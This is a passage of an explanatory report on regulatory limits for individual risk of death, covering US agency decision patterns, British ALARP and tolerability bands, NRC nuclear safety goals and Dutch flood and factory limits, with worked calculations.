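For chemicals that affected the public, agencies acted every time the individual risk was above 4 in 1,000. They did not act when it was below one in a million, except once, at FDA. Travis and colleagues called the higher level *de manifestis*, meaning of obvious concern, and the lower one *de minimis*.

Both levels fell as the expected number of deaths rose:

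| Reach of the hazard | Agencies always acted above | Agencies never acted below |
|---|---|---|
| Small population | about 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Whole US population | about 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The decision depended on how many deaths the hazard might cause, while the number of people exposed was not, by itself, strongly related to the decision. For example, EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, although the most exposed person faced a risk of about one in 1,000. The agency said this risk alone might well have justified a rule, but the expected number of deaths was very low.

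Between the two levels, agencies usually regulated a chemical if doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved, and otherwise did not. This pattern is based on only 23 chemicals.

No statute set these de facto standards. Travis and colleagues inferred them from what agencies did. Like Starr's revealed preferences, they can't show that the tolerated risks were acceptable. But the officials had a written estimate of the risk when they decided, which most drivers and skiers don't have. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed three cases of risk analysis by federal agencies and found the basis for the regulatory decisions unclear.

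Only six of the decisions used to draw the levels in the table were made before 1980, and Travis and colleagues describe that part of their work as essentially a study of the Reagan administration. They say that before 1980, people generally agreed that a de minimis risk was one in a million, regardless of how many people it affected. The more lenient figure of one in 10,000 for small populations came from decisions made after 1983. Travis and colleagues also had to add 19 decisions about workplaces, where agencies usually accept more risk, to supplement the evidence on small groups at high risk.

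They were surprised by how consistent the agencies were. Eight years later, Sadowitz and Graham called the American approach "admittedly chaotic". Both descriptions can be right, because agencies behaved predictably only when a risk was very large or very small. Across the public decisions as a whole, the two levels were 4,000 times apart, and within that gap agencies could regulate one chemical but not another with the same risk. Regulation also didn't usually bring risks down to one in a million. A later study by Travis and Hattemer-Frey, cited in the National Academies Press review, found that 70% of regulated carcinogens still posed a risk above one in a million after regulation, and 30% posed a risk above one in 10,000.

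### An example, from dose to decision

Suppose the mice in the earlier experiment, of which 10 in 100 developed tumours, received 10 milligrams of a solvent per kilogram of body weight every day. Suppose also that the same solvent has leaked into a town's wells, at 35 micrograms per litre. An adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two litres a day takes in 70 micrograms, or one microgram per kilogram, which is a ten-thousandth of the mice's dose.

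The upper limit on the risk to the mice was 19.2%. If people are as sensitive as mice and the risk falls in proportion to the dose, a lifetime of drinking the water carries a risk of 0.192 ÷ 10,000, or about one in 52,000 (1.9 × 10^-5). On Mantel and Bryan's curve, the same dose gives a risk of about one in 1.8 million.

With the straight-line estimate, the decision depends on which programme is responsible:

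- FDA would reject this risk from an animal drug, because it is 19 times the limit.
- EPA's Superfund staff could leave the wells alone, because the risk is within the acceptable range. If they chose to clean the water to one in a million, they would have to reduce the solvent to about 1.8 micrograms per litre.
- If a factory's emissions created the same risk for its most exposed neighbour, EPA would find it below the presumptive ceiling, then ask whether a further reduction was worth the cost.
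- OSHA would not regard it as significant, since it is about a fiftieth of one in 1,000.

Under the patterns that Travis and colleagues found, the number of people exposed would also matter. If 5,000 people drank the water, about one cancer would be expected every 700 years, and agencies had never acted on an individual risk that low in a small population. If the solvent were in the water of all 230 million Americans of the time, it would cause about 63 cancers a year, and the risk would fall between the two levels. Assuming that every case was fatal and that regulation would prevent them all, agencies would probably have acted if regulation cost less than about $126 million a year.

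### Recent rules and reversals

FDA's 1987 rule on carcinogens in food-producing animals was still in force in August 2026 (*Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals*, Code of Federal Regulations), but its wording has changed. The Justice Department concluded that FDA's working definition of "no residue" had no adequate legal basis, and FDA proposed to delete it in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"*. According to *FDA Changes Regulation to Allow Some Carcinogenic Products* (Gaffney, 2012), FDA also redefined the concentration it would accept in 2012. Until then, it had been the concentration that gave test animals a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer.

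The permitted risk remains zero for additives that the Delaney Clause still covers. In January 2025, FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food because the dye had caused cancer in male rats, although the agency did not think the same mechanism would cause cancer in people.

EPA used its ceiling of one in 10,000 in 2024, when it tightened the rules for chemical plants and medical sterilisers that emit ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas. In July 2025 President Trump exempted some of these facilities from the new rules for two years, but the ceiling did not change. The Clean Air Act sets one in a million as the trigger for a second look at air pollutants, so only Congress can remove it. EPA can revise the Superfund range, because it is in a regulation.

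## The British bands of unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable risk

HSE sorts risks into three bands. It treats the highest risks as unacceptable whatever their benefits, and the lowest as broadly acceptable. In between, a risk is tolerable only if whoever creates it has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. American agencies had drifted into a similar pattern by the 1980s, but HSE published its bands and asked the public to comment on them.

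### From one power station to every workplace

The framework came out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, reported in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. He recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk it considered tolerable.

HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It acknowledged that many experts thought the subject too difficult for most people, or expected a public discussion to provoke needless objections. HSE disagreed, holding that experts alone should not make the final judgement about a risk, because the people who bear it should also have a say.

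A second inquiry, into a proposed power station at Hinkley Point, examined the document closely and broadly accepted it. HSE revised it in 1992. By then HSE was using the same approach for other major industrial hazards, and in 2001 *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended it to all the risks HSE regulates. HSE received more than 150 responses to the draft, and reports that none identified an area where the proposed criteria would cause difficulties.

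### The three numbers and the reasons for them

The boundaries are yearly risks of death to an individual:

| Band | Workers | Public | What a firm must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Nothing will do: it must cut the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | It follows good practice, and any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth |
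| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | It follows up-to-date good practice |

The limit for workers is based on risks that workers already ran. HSE describes a risk of one in 1,000 as the most that is just tolerable for any substantial group of workers over a large part of their working lives. The 1988 document's list of everyday risks gives the same figure for high-risk groups in industries such as mining. This reasoning is open to the objection that Otway and Cohen made to Starr, since miners running such a risk doesn't show that it was acceptable.

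HSE made the limit for the public ten times stricter than the limit for workers because the public has the risk imposed on it for the benefit of society. It does not explain why it chose a factor of ten. Applying Starr's factor of 1,000 to the workers' limit would have given one in a million. However, the public limit of one in 10,000 was roughly the average person's risk of dying in a traffic accident at the time, when more than 5,000 people were killed on British roads each year.

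HSE gives two reasons for setting the lower boundary at one in a million a year. That risk is very small compared with background mortality, which HSE puts at about one in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. It is also roughly the risk people accept from gas and electricity at home because of their benefits.

These limits are yearly, so they look lenient by American standards once the risk is added up over many years. A worker who spent 45 years at the British limit would have about a one in 23 chance of being killed by the job, 44 times the risk that OSHA treats as significant. A neighbour who spent 70 years at the public limit would have about a one in 143 chance of being killed, some 70 times EPA's presumptive ceiling for air pollutants. But the American figures are for cancer rather than death, and often rest on cautious upper estimates. A British firm that only just meets the limit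 also has to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk.

The limits are HSE policy, and exceeding one is not in itself an offence, but the duty to reduce risks is law. HSE also considers public concern about a hazard, including concern about accidents that could kill many people at once, and says such concerns often matter more than individual risk in deciding what is unacceptable.

### What "reasonably practicable" requires

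The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually call this reducing a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal decided whether the Coal Board should have secured the roof and sides of a mine road. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner could leave the risk alone only if there was "a gross disproportion between them".

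A safety measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. Another judge in the case said that cost should carry less weight as the risk increases. HSE takes this to mean that the permitted ratio of cost to benefit should rise with the risk, though it acknowledges in its guidance for inspectors that no authoritative case law settles the point.

The cost of a measure includes installation, maintenance and lost production, minus any savings it brings to the firm. A struggling firm has to meet the same standard as a rich one. If several measures pass the test, the firm must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and almost as effective.

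Most firms never do this calculation. HSE says that probably most of its judgements involve comparing a firm's precautions with relevant good practice, meaning precautions that HSE already accepts as sufficient for that kind of hazard. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, works in a similar way. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* explains that "good" does not mean "best", and that a firm may use a different method if it reduces the risk enough. An industry's usual practice may fall short of good practice.

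Calculations matter more for unusual or serious hazards. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was for inspectors of chemical plants and other sites where a major accident could happen. Under it, a firm whose risks were in the tolerable band had to explain what more it could do and why it hadn't done it. The closer the risk was to the upper limit, the more thorough the explanation had to be. Even in the broadly acceptable band, a firm was expected to consider obvious and cheap improvements.

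### A worked example

Suppose a chemical works exposes 400 neighbours to a one in 100,000 (10^-5) risk of death each year. This is a tenth of the public limit and ten times the broadly acceptable level, so it falls in the tolerable band. An automatic shut-off system would halve the risk for 25 years and cost £200,000. The withdrawn guidance values each death prevented at about £1.65 million, in 2008 prices. Leaving aside injuries and any discounting of future benefits, the calculation is:

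1. Without the system, the expected number of deaths is 400 × 10^-5 = 0.004 a year, or one every 250 years.
2. Halving the risk prevents 0.002 deaths a year, or 0.05 over 25 years.
3. Those 0.05 deaths are worth 0.05 × £1.65 million = £82,500.
4. The cost is therefore about 2.4 times the benefit.

An ordinary cost–benefit test would reject the system. Under ALARP, the firm can reject it only if a cost-to-benefit ratio of 2.4 is grossly disproportionate at this level of risk. The guidance assumes that the permitted ratio, called the disproportion factor, is at least 1 in the tolerable band, and mentions a suggested maximum of 10. It does not settle how the factor should rise between those values.

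If the factor rises in a straight line from 1 at a risk of one in a million to 10 at one in 10,000, it is 1.8 for this plant, and the firm can refuse to install the system. If it rises by the same multiple with every tenfold increase in risk, it is 3.2, and the firm has to install it. HSE has no formula for choosing between these, and tells inspectors to consider all the circumstances.

If there were only 40 neighbours, each would face the same risk as before, but the benefit would be £8,250 and the ratio would be 24, so the firm could refuse even with a factor of 10. The limits protect each person equally however many are exposed, but ALARP requires more spending where more people live nearby.

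The rule about choosing the safest option can be expensive. Suppose the firm could instead remove 80% of the risk for £40,000 or 90% for £200,000. The second option would prevent 0.09 deaths, worth £148,500, so it costs only 1.3 times its benefit and passes on either version of the factor. Because HSE compares each option with the present situation, the firm would have to buy it. But the extra £160,000 would prevent only another 0.01 deaths, or £16 million per death prevented.

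### Adding up a person's risks

A firm can misuse the limits by applying them to one kind of accident at a time. Suppose a plant could have 30 kinds of accident, each with a five in a million yearly chance of killing the nearest resident. Each is well below the limit of one in 10,000, but together they give the resident a yearly risk of about 1.5 in 10,000, which is unacceptable.

The same mistake can make a tolerable risk look broadly acceptable. If each of the 30 scenarios had a risk of 0.8 in a million, a firm that checked them separately might conclude that it had little more to do. But the resident's total risk would be 24 in a million, so the firm would need to make a proper ALARP case.

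HSE tells firms to look at the "full picture" and not to assess hazards in isolation, one location at a time or over a short period. A straightforward way to do this is to add up all the risks that the plant poses to each hypothetical person and compare the total with the limit. An engineer who needs a target for a single scenario can divide the limit among the scenarios. If the limit is one in 10,000 and there are 30 scenarios, an equal share is one in 300,000.

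Adding risks together also affects whether a safety measure is worth its cost. A sprinkler system might look too expensive as protection against any one fire but be well worth its price as protection against all of them.

This correction covers only the risks that one firm is responsible for. ONR expects the operators of neighbouring sites to consider the risks their sites pose to each other, but a firm's legal duty covers only its own undertaking. Someone living between two plants run by different firms could therefore face a risk just under the limit from each, and a total risk of nearly twice the limit.

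### The nuclear regulator's targets

ONR turns HSE's two boundaries into pairs of targets, which it calls basic safety levels and basic safety objectives. For any individual's yearly risk of death from accidents, on or off the site, the level is one in 10,000 (10^-4) and the objective is one in a million (10^-6). This level is ten times stricter than HSE's general limit for workers, but it excludes radiation from normal operation, which has its own targets.

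ONR expects a new plant to meet at least the basic safety level. If the risk from an existing plant exceeds that level, ONR will consider closing the plant or restricting its work, unless the operator has a plan to reduce the risk and can show that no quicker remedy is reasonably practicable. Once a plant meets the basic safety objective, ONR's inspectors stop pressing for improvements, but the operator must still by law make any that are reasonably practicable.

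The targets for normal operation are radiation doses, measured in millisieverts (mSv). Regulators convert doses to risks by assuming that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. On this assumption, each millisievert adds a one in 20,000 chance of eventually dying of cancer. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) gives the doses below, and the risks follow from the same assumption.

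| Source or limit | Dose (mSv) | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit for workers, per year | 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average exposure in Cornwall, per year | 8.3 | 1 in 2,400 |
| Average exposure in the UK, per year | 2.7 | 1 in 7,400 |
| Legal limit for the public, per year | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| ONR's objective for radiation workers, per year | 1 | 1 in 20,000 |
| One transatlantic flight | 0.08 | 1 in 250,000 |
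| ONR's objective for the public, per year | 0.02 | 1 in a million |

The legal limit on workers' radiation exposure matches HSE's risk limit of one in 1,000, and the objective for public exposure matches its broadly acceptable level. The average Briton's exposure comes almost entirely from natural sources and medical procedures, and it carries a higher risk than HSE would let a factory impose on its neighbours.

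John Fingleton, an economist who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, considers the public objective far too strict because it is less than a hundredth of the dose people receive anyway. He also points out that the effects of such small doses are very uncertain. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the objective covers only the dose a power station adds, and people don't usually think that a natural hazard entitles a company to impose a similar one. It would be better to compare the cost of reducing doses this far with the number of deaths prevented.

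The taskforce does have some evidence on cost. When a Japanese-designed reactor went through British assessment, the designers added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that is the limit for the public, the filters lowered a person's yearly risk by about one in 200 million. In another dispute over the same design, some inspectors questioned the position of the spent fuel pool, and one proposed alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR accepted the original design after much delay and expense.

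The standards also appear to have tightened for reasons unrelated to danger. The regulator lowered its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had barely changed. Defenders reply that the objectives are only meant to show inspectors when to stop. Fingleton says that operators and inspectors treat them as targets, and that operators often find it easier to pay for another precaution than to argue.

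### The 2025 proposals and what has happened since

The taskforce published its final report in November 2025, with 47 recommendations. Three of them would change how regulators apply the framework to nuclear power:

- The government, rather than the regulators, should define which nuclear risks are tolerable. Regulators should then presume that any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level is already ALARP, unless there are strong reasons to think otherwise.
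- Regulators should review their numerical targets to fit the new definitions and international practice.
- The law should require measures that are proportionate to the risk, and drop the test of gross disproportion. One consideration would be whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity.

The last of these could affect every British employer, because the taskforce wanted to clarify the Health and Safety at Work Act itself. For the chemical works, a disproportion factor of 1 would lower the maximum the firm had to spend on the shut-off system to £82,500. But the proposal doesn't set a factor, so a court might still require some bias towards safety when the risk is high.

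The legal case for the change is respectable but unsettled. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), Lord Mance said in the Supreme Court that the gross disproportion test was "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. Fingleton reports that lawyers disagree about whether this remark is binding. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) says that the taskforce's replacement is the same in substance as one his law firm, Burges Salmon, had submitted to it.

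The UK government's *Nuclear industry principles to guide the application* (2025) introduced new guidance on ALARP on 26 November 2025, without changing the legal duties. Regulators and industry representatives helped to write its nine principles, according to ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). In instructions that the UK government also published on 26 November, the prime minister told the sector to record the decision and move on where a further precaution would bring only marginal benefit.

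The UK government gave its full response in March 2026, in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). It had accepted all the recommendations in principle, but its plans on risk were more cautious than the taskforce's. It promised an expert panel to define the terms of the framework for nuclear power by June 2026. The panel would not reconsider the framework itself, the legal dose limits or the assumption that risk is proportional to dose. The government also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation after a consultation, and to finalise any changes by the end of the year. Defining the term is a smaller change than abolishing the test, and the government presented it as help for employers in the nuclear industry.

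Critics think the whole programme gives safety too little weight. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, of the University of Sussex, argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that it rests on assumption rather than evidence and downplays the risks. British Safety Council's *Is workplace health safe in 2026* objects to the idea that ALARP has come to favour human health too heavily over economic benefit. The taskforce says it does not intend to weaken nuclear safety. The taskforce's case is strongest for precautions like the air filters, where the reduction in risk was minute, and weaker near the upper limit, where the gross disproportion test makes operators pay for protection that the people most at risk might not get if costs and benefits were weighed evenly.

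In July 2026 ONR opened a consultation on a new edition of its Safety Assessment Principles, the document inspectors use to judge nuclear safety, and it expected to publish the final version in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps the rule that no individual may bear an unacceptable risk. It also states that the principles are not sufficient on their own as design standards. A separate ONR policy describes relevant good practice as a regulator's concept, not a legal requirement.

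In September, ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers what else they had changed or planned to change to speed up licensing (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). The government was late with its own part. Only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress by the end of September, according to a Centre for British Progress assessment cited in Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). Some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days overdue, so ONR's consultation closed before the government had settled all the definitions that the new guidance was supposed to follow.

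## Limits set as a small fraction of the risks people already face

HSE defends its boundary of one in a million a year partly by pointing out how small it is beside background mortality. Some regulators calculate the limit from background mortality in the first place. They take a death rate that people already face, choose a small fraction of it, and adopt the product as the limit:

limit = fraction × background death rate

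These limits rest on the premise that a small addition to an existing risk is acceptable. The physicist Alvin Weinberg makes this case for radiation in *Science and Its Limits*. He reasons that people have always lived with natural radiation and the species has survived, so natural radiation can't be very harmful. An artificial dose that is small by comparison should be acceptable, and any harm it does will never be detectable. Weinberg's colleague Howard Adler suggested allowing as much extra radiation as the standard deviation of the natural level, about 0.2 mSv a year. Using British regulators' conversion, a year of that dose adds a one in 100,000 chance of eventually dying of cancer, which is ten times HSE's broadly acceptable level. Weinberg concedes that any such cut-off is "somewhat arbitrary".

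The survival of the species is weak evidence here, because a hazard could kill one person in 50 after middle age without endangering the species.

### The American nuclear safety goals

The best-known limits of this kind are the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted for nuclear power plants in 1986. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, two inquiries told the agency to explain more clearly how safe a reactor had to be. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the proposals that followed. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, wanted a limit of one in 100,000 a year for the most exposed neighbour, because this would not significantly raise anyone's risk of dying. Starr proposed an upper bound of one in 10,000, which he considered a normal risk of everyday life, and a design target of one in 100 million,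 about a hundredth of the risk from natural hazards. These figures differ by up to a factor of 10,000, although all came from comparisons with risks people already faced.

NRC chose 0.1% and applied it to two background rates. For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. In the 1980s accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the goals work out as follows:

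- Prompt death: 0.001 × 5 × 10^-4 = 5 × 10^-7 a year, or one in 2 million.
- Cancer death: 0.001 × 2 × 10^-3 = 2 × 10^-6 a year, or one in 500,000.

The 0.1% is a share of other risks, but it is easy to mistake for a probability of death. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024), a paper on regulating AI, says that plants must keep the risk of fatalities below 0.1%, and explains in a footnote that this is relative to other risks. A 0.1% yearly chance of prompt death would be 2,000 times the actual goal.

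The NRC set the limit at 0.1% of the risk people already face because it judged that a plant's neighbours would then have "no special concern" about living near it. It also said that a larger added risk would not necessarily be significant, and many in the industry had argued for 1%.

The area over which NRC averages the risk matters as much as the fraction. Its drafts of 1982 and 1983 averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, and the final version cut the distance to ten. If people are spread evenly and all the harm falls within ten miles, the risk looks 25 times smaller when averaged over 50 miles than over ten. NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety supported the change and also pointed out that the cancer goal protects individuals rather than society, since the limit is the same whether 1,000 people live nearby or a million.

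Analysts estimate risks this small by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an accident. Suppose a reactor's core melts once in 10,000 years, one melt in ten releases a large amount of radioactive material, and a release kills 5% of the people within a mile. Their annual risk of prompt death is 10^-4 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 × 10^-7, which equals the goal. The first two figures are the maximums that the advisory committee recommended in 1987. NRC's policy statement suggested a stricter guideline of less than one large release in a million years of operation. A reactor that met it would satisfy the goal even if a release killed half the people within a mile.

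In 1990 NRC estimated that a typical pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type, posed a prompt-death risk of 2 in 100 million a year to the average person living nearby. That is a twenty-fifth of the goal for prompt deaths, and the estimated cancer risk was a thousandth of the cancer goal. Such estimates are very uncertain, as NRC acknowledged in 1986 when it said that the goals should not be the sole basis for licensing a plant. The goals are a policy statement, not a regulation, but they have influenced decisions about when to require safety improvements.

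### Dutch factories and European railways

The Dutch limit for people living near hazardous plants uses the death rate of the safest age group. In the 1980s about one in 10,000 Dutch children aged 10 to 14 died each year, the lowest rate at any age. The government decided that a plant should add no more than 1% to this, which gives 10^-6 a year. To apply the limit, analysts calculate the risk to an imaginary person who stands outdoors at one spot all year, then draw a line on the map through the points where that risk is one in a million. Local authorities may not allow new houses, schools or hospitals inside the line. (Separate Dutch rules deal with accidents that could kill many people at once.)

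The European railway standard EN 50126 describes a similar rule, called minimum endogenous mortality, as one of several ways to decide whether a new system is safe enough. Endogenous mortality here means deaths from technology, such as transport, machinery and sports equipment, and excludes disease and congenital conditions. The standard puts the lowest rate, for ages 5 to 15, at 2 × 10^-4 a year. The rule assumes that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems at once, so each may contribute a twentieth of this rate, or 10^-5 a year.

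That background figure looks too high. In 2025 the US death rate from all causes between the ages of 5 and 14 was 1.4 × 10^-4, so the rate from technology alone must have been lower. A twentieth of the all-cause rate would be 7 × 10^-6.

| Limit | Background death rate, per year | Fraction | Result, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, prompt death | 5 × 10^-4 (accidents) | 0.1% | 5 × 10^-7 |
| NRC, cancer death | 2 × 10^-3 (cancer) | 0.1% | 2 × 10^-6 |
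| Dutch hazardous plants | 10^-4 (all causes, ages 10–14) | 1% | 10^-6 |
| European railways | 2 × 10^-4 (technology, ages 5–15) | 5% | 10^-5 |

### Is a small addition acceptable?

The limits in the table differ twentyfold, and other combinations of background risk and fraction would differ far more. Taking 0.1% of the Dutch children's death rate would give a limit of one in 10 million, while taking 5% of the average American's death rate from all causes would give about one in 2,200. A regulator who can choose both the background risk and the fraction can reach almost any limit between these, so the calculation does little to justify the limit chosen.

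A good reason to use the death rate of children is that it gives everyone the limit that suits a healthy child. If the acceptable added risk were instead 1% of each person's own background risk, then on American figures for 2025 a factory could impose 1.4 micromorts a year on a child of ten and nearly 1,300 on someone over 85. That rule would favor putting dangerous factories next to nursing homes. But using the lowest rate for everyone also abandons part of the premise, which is that people who already face a high risk have less reason to object to more.

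The method also allows each new hazard its own fraction of the background risk. A thousand hazards that each add 0.1% to a person's risk of accidental death will double it. The railway rule allows for this with its 20 systems, but that number is a guess. If all 20 were new and ran at the limit, together they would add as much risk as the entire original background. NRC's advisory committee supported a similar principle within a single plant, where no one type of accident should account for more than about a tenth of a goal. None of the limits in the table requires anyone to keep a total across industries. Once a hazard is operating, the deaths it causes also count toward the background risk used to set the next hazard's limit.

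Another difficulty is that the limit changes with background mortality even when the hazard stays the same. If a new vaccine halved child deaths, the Dutch method would halve the permitted risk from a chemical plant, although the plant had become no more dangerous. A country where children died ten times as often could allow its factories to be ten times as deadly. Safer countries tend to be richer and can afford more protection, which might justify their stricter limits, but then the reason is wealth, and a regulator should look at costs directly.

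Background rates can also rise. Accidents killed about 223,000 Americans in 2023, or 6.6 in 10,000, and nearly half of those deaths were from poisoning, mainly by drugs. If the NRC updated its baseline, the prompt-death goal would loosen by about a third, largely because more people now die of overdoses. Analysts have avoided this absurd result by continuing to use figures from the 1980s, which is sensible but makes the goal a fixed number based on the risks people faced then.

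Otway and Cohen's objection to Starr also applies here, because a background risk that a country tolerates, such as death on the roads, may not be acceptable. When a limit is set as a fraction of the existing cancer rate, past pollution slightly raises the allowance for new pollution, because industrial chemicals cause some of those cancers.

Weinberg's point about detection is correct. It is a good reason not to expect proof from health statistics, but it doesn't show that the deaths are unimportant. Suppose 100,000 people live within ten miles of a nuclear plant that just meets the cancer goal. About 200 of them die of cancer each year from other causes, with random variation of about 14 either way, and the plant adds 0.2. The plant would kill one person every five years on average, but it would take some 20,000 years of records for its contribution to reach twice the random variation.

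The comparison with background mortality is more useful for setting priorities. The National Academies' *Commentary on Representative Safety Goals and Approaches* observes that activities contributing less than 0.1% of the average yearly risk of death or disability rarely attract intensive regulation. An agency with a limited budget can usually save more lives by working on the other 99.9% of the risk. But this doesn't excuse a company that could remove a small risk cheaply, because the agency's budget doesn't prevent the company from acting.

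### Why floods and rockets have different limits

The Netherlands allows ten times as much risk from floods as from factories. Since 2017 Dutch law has aimed to keep the yearly risk of death from flooding at or below 10^-5 by 2050 for everyone living behind the main dikes and dunes. The authorities calculate this risk by multiplying the chance of a flood by the share of people who would not leave in time and by the chance that the flood would kill someone who stayed. If half the residents of a district could leave and a flood would kill 1% of the rest, the risk is 0.005 times the chance of a flood, so the limit permits one flood in 500 years, compared with one in 5,000 under a limit of 10^-6.

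The gap is wider than tenfold, because the flood calculation allows for evacuation while the factory calculation assumes that the neighbour never leaves. There are good reasons for the gap. A factory creates its risk, and most of the profit goes to people who don't live beside it, whereas a dike reduces a natural risk for the people behind it, who also help pay for it through their taxes. Local authorities can keep houses away from a chemical works, but more than half of the Netherlands is prone to flooding, and strengthening so many dikes to meet a limit of 10^-6 would be enormously expensive. The limit of 10^-5 is also only a minimum level of protection, and dikes must meet a stricter standard where a flood would do enough damage, or kill enough people, to justify the cost.

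For commercial space launches, the US Federal Aviation Administration limits any member of the public's risk of death or serious injury to one in a million per launch. Including serious injury makes this somewhat stricter than the same limit on deaths alone. The limit applies to each launch separately, which was nearly the same as a yearly limit when launches were rare. But if a site launched 100 rockets a year and each put the same neighbour at the maximum risk, that person's yearly risk would be about one in 10,000, or 100 times the Dutch limit for factories.

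### What the 2025 executive order has changed

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. It told the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, the assumption British regulators use to convert radiation doses to risks. It also told the agency to reconsider the rule that anyone using radioactive material must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which closely resembles the British ALARP.

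The NRC published its proposal in July 2026. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the proposal keeps the model but drops ALARA. Licensees would instead follow a "graded approach", with stricter precautions as workers' doses get closer to the limits (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). The Department of Energy, which oversees its own reactors, had already abandoned ALARA. None of the major provisions of the NRC's proposal would change the 1986 safety goals.

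NRC (2026) says that the proposal maintains the existing dose limits for workers and the public. However, the text of the proposed rule would allow case-by-case variances from the public limits, with adequate controls, and would let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within bounds.

The workers' limit is itself based on a background risk, but is set at roughly 100% of it. In 1991 the NRC set the limit so that a radiation worker's risk of fatal cancer from the job would be about the same as the risk of death in other industries. The limit is 50 mSv a year, two and a half times the British one. Under the British conversion from dose to risk, each year at the limit adds about a one in 400 chance of dying of cancer, though most workers receive far smaller doses.

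For the public, ALARA has mattered more than the dose limit. The limit is 1 mSv a year, as in Britain, and the risk at that dose is 25 times the 1986 cancer goal. But NRC's numerical guide for applying ALARA to a reactor's emissions is 0.05 mSv a year, a risk of one in 400,000, which is close to the goal. NRC proposes a revised constraint on emissions that would leave an "ample margin" below the dose limit. Without ALARA, how well people living near reactors are protected will depend largely on where NRC sets that constraint.

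NRC's case against ALARA resembles Fingleton's complaint about British practice. The agency says that licensees can't tell when they have reduced doses enough, that inspectors may enforce the rule inconsistently, and that companies often spend far more to avoid a given dose than NRC's benchmark recommends. In 2021, NRC rejected petitions to abolish ALARA and stressed that the rule required only reasonable measures, a description it still considers accurate. In its draft analysis, NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, although it could not quantify every effect.

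The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) accuses the NRC of giving in to political pressure while confirming the science behind the linear no-threshold model. The criticism is fair, because if every dose carries some risk, doses below the limit can still cause harm and are worth reducing when that is cheap. The NRC could have dealt with excessive spending by capping what licensees had to pay to avoid a given dose.

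The rule was still a proposal when *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on it on 27 August 2026. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives 23 November, 18 months after the order, as the deadline for final rules, but the agency's chairman had conceded to reporters, including Power Magazine's, that some would be late. NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order on 22 October. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the change, which is unrelated to radiation limits, lets companies support their applications with test data from government demonstration reactors.

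## Whether a fixed limit on individual risk can be justified

A fixed limit sets the same maximum risk for everyone, regardless of how many people a hazard affects or how much it would cost to reduce. Comparisons with background mortality do little to justify any particular number, but there are better arguments for having some limit.

### The case for a limit

A limit on individual risk protects each person, however few are exposed. Suppose a smelter exposes each of the ten people who live beside it to a one in 1,000 risk of death each year. The expected number of deaths is one a century, so an agency that considered only total deaths would have little reason to act. But each neighbour would have about a 3% chance of being killed by the smelter over 30 years. HSE's limit for the public would rule out that risk even if only one person were exposed.

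An agency can also announce a limit in advance. A company then knows, before it builds a plant, how low the risk must be, and the neighbours can compare the plant's estimated risk with a published number without following an argument about costs. A published limit also leaves an official under pressure from a large employer less room to make an exception.

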